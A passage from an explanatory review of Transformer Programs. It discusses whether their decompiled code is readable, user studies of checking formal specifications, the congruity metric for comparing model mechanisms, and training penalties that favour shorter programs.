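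He also warns against taking a linear model's weights at face value. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes age and other signs of vulnerability. The classifier in a Transformer Program has the same problem. In the first ranking program, each 4 that the head counts lowers the score for 3 by about 2.1. This doesn't mean that 4s are generally evidence against 3, because training fitted that weight together with those of all the other variables.

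Defenders can answer that solvers and exhaustive tests can check complete code even if no one understands the algorithm. But exhaustive tests, like those in the histogram repair, don't need readable code either, so this is more an argument for small, well-defined tasks than for readable code.

A better argument for the code is that it can explain single answers exactly. The scores in the ranking example add up to the program's decision, and no hidden path can supply information that the code leaves out. With an ordinary transformer, a researcher who found the same count would also have to show that nothing else in the network carried it. This advantage remains even if nobody can state the whole algorithm, but Friedman and colleagues claim more in their abstract, where they call the programs "easy to interpret".

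### Can people check formal descriptions?

So far, judgements about readability have come from the researchers who built or audited the programs. For instance, Friedman and colleagues report that heads with several matches per query value were harder to understand, but they don't describe a test with other readers. No user study of decompiled neural networks appears to have been published.

The closest evidence on whether people can check exact rules comes from robotics. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested signal temporal logic, a formal language for constraints on how a system behaves over time. A constraint might require a robot's height to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. They found 25 papers that claimed such rules, some of them learned from data, were interpretable to humans, but none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

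They recruited 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods, and taught them a version of capture the flag played on a grid. Each participant then saw 30 game configurations, each with a set of constraints on the blue team's plans. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win the game. There were three possible answers:

- Every permitted plan wins.
- No plan can meet the constraints.
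- At least one permitted plan loses.

The participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would average 33%, but always answering "valid" would average 50%, because half of the 60 cases in the experiment were valid.

Participants did better than chance when the constraints were valid, but were usually wrong when the constraints allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A reader of a Transformer Program could make the same mistake by following the code on a few examples where it works and concluding that it always works.

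Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy somewhat, but the 13 participants who reported a lot of it were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between constraints shown as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, though participants tended to prefer the text. *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (2024), a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method.

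These results don't transfer directly to Python code. The notation and the game were new to most participants, while a programmer auditing a model would know the language and could run the code. Participants also had to reason about all possible plans, which is harder than simulating a program. In an earlier experiment by Greenman and others with a related logic, participants only had to decide whether one sequence of events met a rule. Siu and colleagues report that those participants were more accurate, but they had also studied the logic and had only two answers to choose from.

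Still, the study is a reason to doubt that a precise description is automatically useful to people. Its specifications contained only 17 to 49 symbols, far fewer than even a short Transformer Program.

Studies of ordinary software show how researchers could test such programs directly. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) describes an experiment by Nguyen and others in which 50 computer science students predicted the exact output of Python and JavaScript functions for a given input. All the functions had fewer than 15 lines, and some had been deliberately made hard to read. The same method would work for a single head or lookup table, and then for several together.

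How decompiled code is presented may also matter. *StackSight* (2024) tests a tool that decompiles WebAssembly, a low-level format for programs that run in web browsers. In a study with 15 engineering students and professional developers, people gave at least 20% more correct answers about what a program did when they read the tool's output instead of a baseline version. Only two or three people answered each question, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that better names and structure could also help readers of Transformer Programs.

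### Do programs with the same behaviour explain the same thing?

Two programs can agree on every input and still work differently. A general sorting rule and the learned sorting model that makes no errors give the same answers on all 19,530 inputs, but the general rule also covers longer strings, while the learned program is undefined beyond its maximum length. The two would also respond differently if somebody removed one step.

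*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to detect such differences without first working out either algorithm. Researchers take a model and alter parts that don't affect its behaviour, which gives a variant that should still run the same algorithm. They then check whether the model's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of a second model. If the two models run different algorithms, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they run the same one, this should happen about half the time. With p for the share of comparisons in which a model is closer to its own variant, the score is:

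```
congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|
```

A p of 0.5 gives the highest score, 1, and a p of 1 gives the lowest, 0.

The researchers tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for it. Four sort the list and compare the result with the correct order, and two count to find duplicates. They compiled each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their behaviour hardly distinguished them.

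Models based on the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method therefore distinguished sorting from counting approaches and scored different ways of sorting as partly similar.

Congruity also gave plausible results for larger models. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia model families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

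On this account, Transformer Programs that behave the same way don't necessarily have the same explanation. Lee and colleagues' five retrained histogram models all answer every input correctly, but tracing one doesn't show how the other four count. A test like congruity could indicate whether one model's explanation also applies to another, but it wouldn't provide an explanation, and the published experiments don't include trained Transformer Programs.

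The paper's theory also helps to explain why exact code can be unsatisfying. It treats an interpretation as a simplified version of a model's computation. Any computation is trivially an interpretation of itself, one that is perfectly faithful but no simpler. At the other extreme, describing the model as a single step from input to output is as simple as possible but leaves out how the model works, so a useful explanation lies somewhere between the two.

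The code of a Transformer Program is close to the first extreme. It keeps almost every detail, apart from the internal weights of the feed-forward modules. Explaining the algorithm requires deciding which details to leave out, and the conversion procedure doesn't do that.

### Training for shorter programs

One possible remedy is to make training prefer programs that are easier to understand. Friedman and colleagues suggest this for future work, along with better methods for analysing programs automatically. The simplest version would add a penalty for size:

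```
loss = prediction error + λ · program size
```

A larger λ would favour shorter programs even if they made more mistakes. The choices are still probabilities during training, but the procedure could penalise the program's expected size, much as Huang and colleagues penalise the expected number of open connections when they prune an ordinary transformer.

Related methods have had mixed results. A penalty on the final layer shortened the Discrete Transformer's programs while keeping errors low. Lai-Dang and colleagues' new relaxation, used alone, made a frequency-ranking program shorter but less accurate. A penalty can help when an accurate short program exists and training can find it. Frequency ranking may not meet either condition at the sizes tested.

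How the penalty measures size also matters. If it counted only lines of code, training could move more of the computation into the classifier's weights, which aren't part of the code. Large tables cause a similar problem in Lee and colleagues' handwritten ranking program and in the short programs that Huang and colleagues recover from ordinary transformers.

Even a good measure of size may not predict what people understand. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length or nesting on accuracy. They saw a slight trend towards more errors on complex specifications, which a wider range of sizes might have made clearer. They describe the preference for concise specifications as reasonable but unsupported by experiments.

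*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measures more directly how well people understand mathematical formulas. Survey participants answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how it behaves when one variable changes within a range. The first kind of question measures simulatability and the second decomposability. Researchers could use answers to similar questions about the heads, tables and classifier weights in Transformer Programs to design a penalty based on what readers find difficult, rather than on the assumption that fewer lines are always easier.
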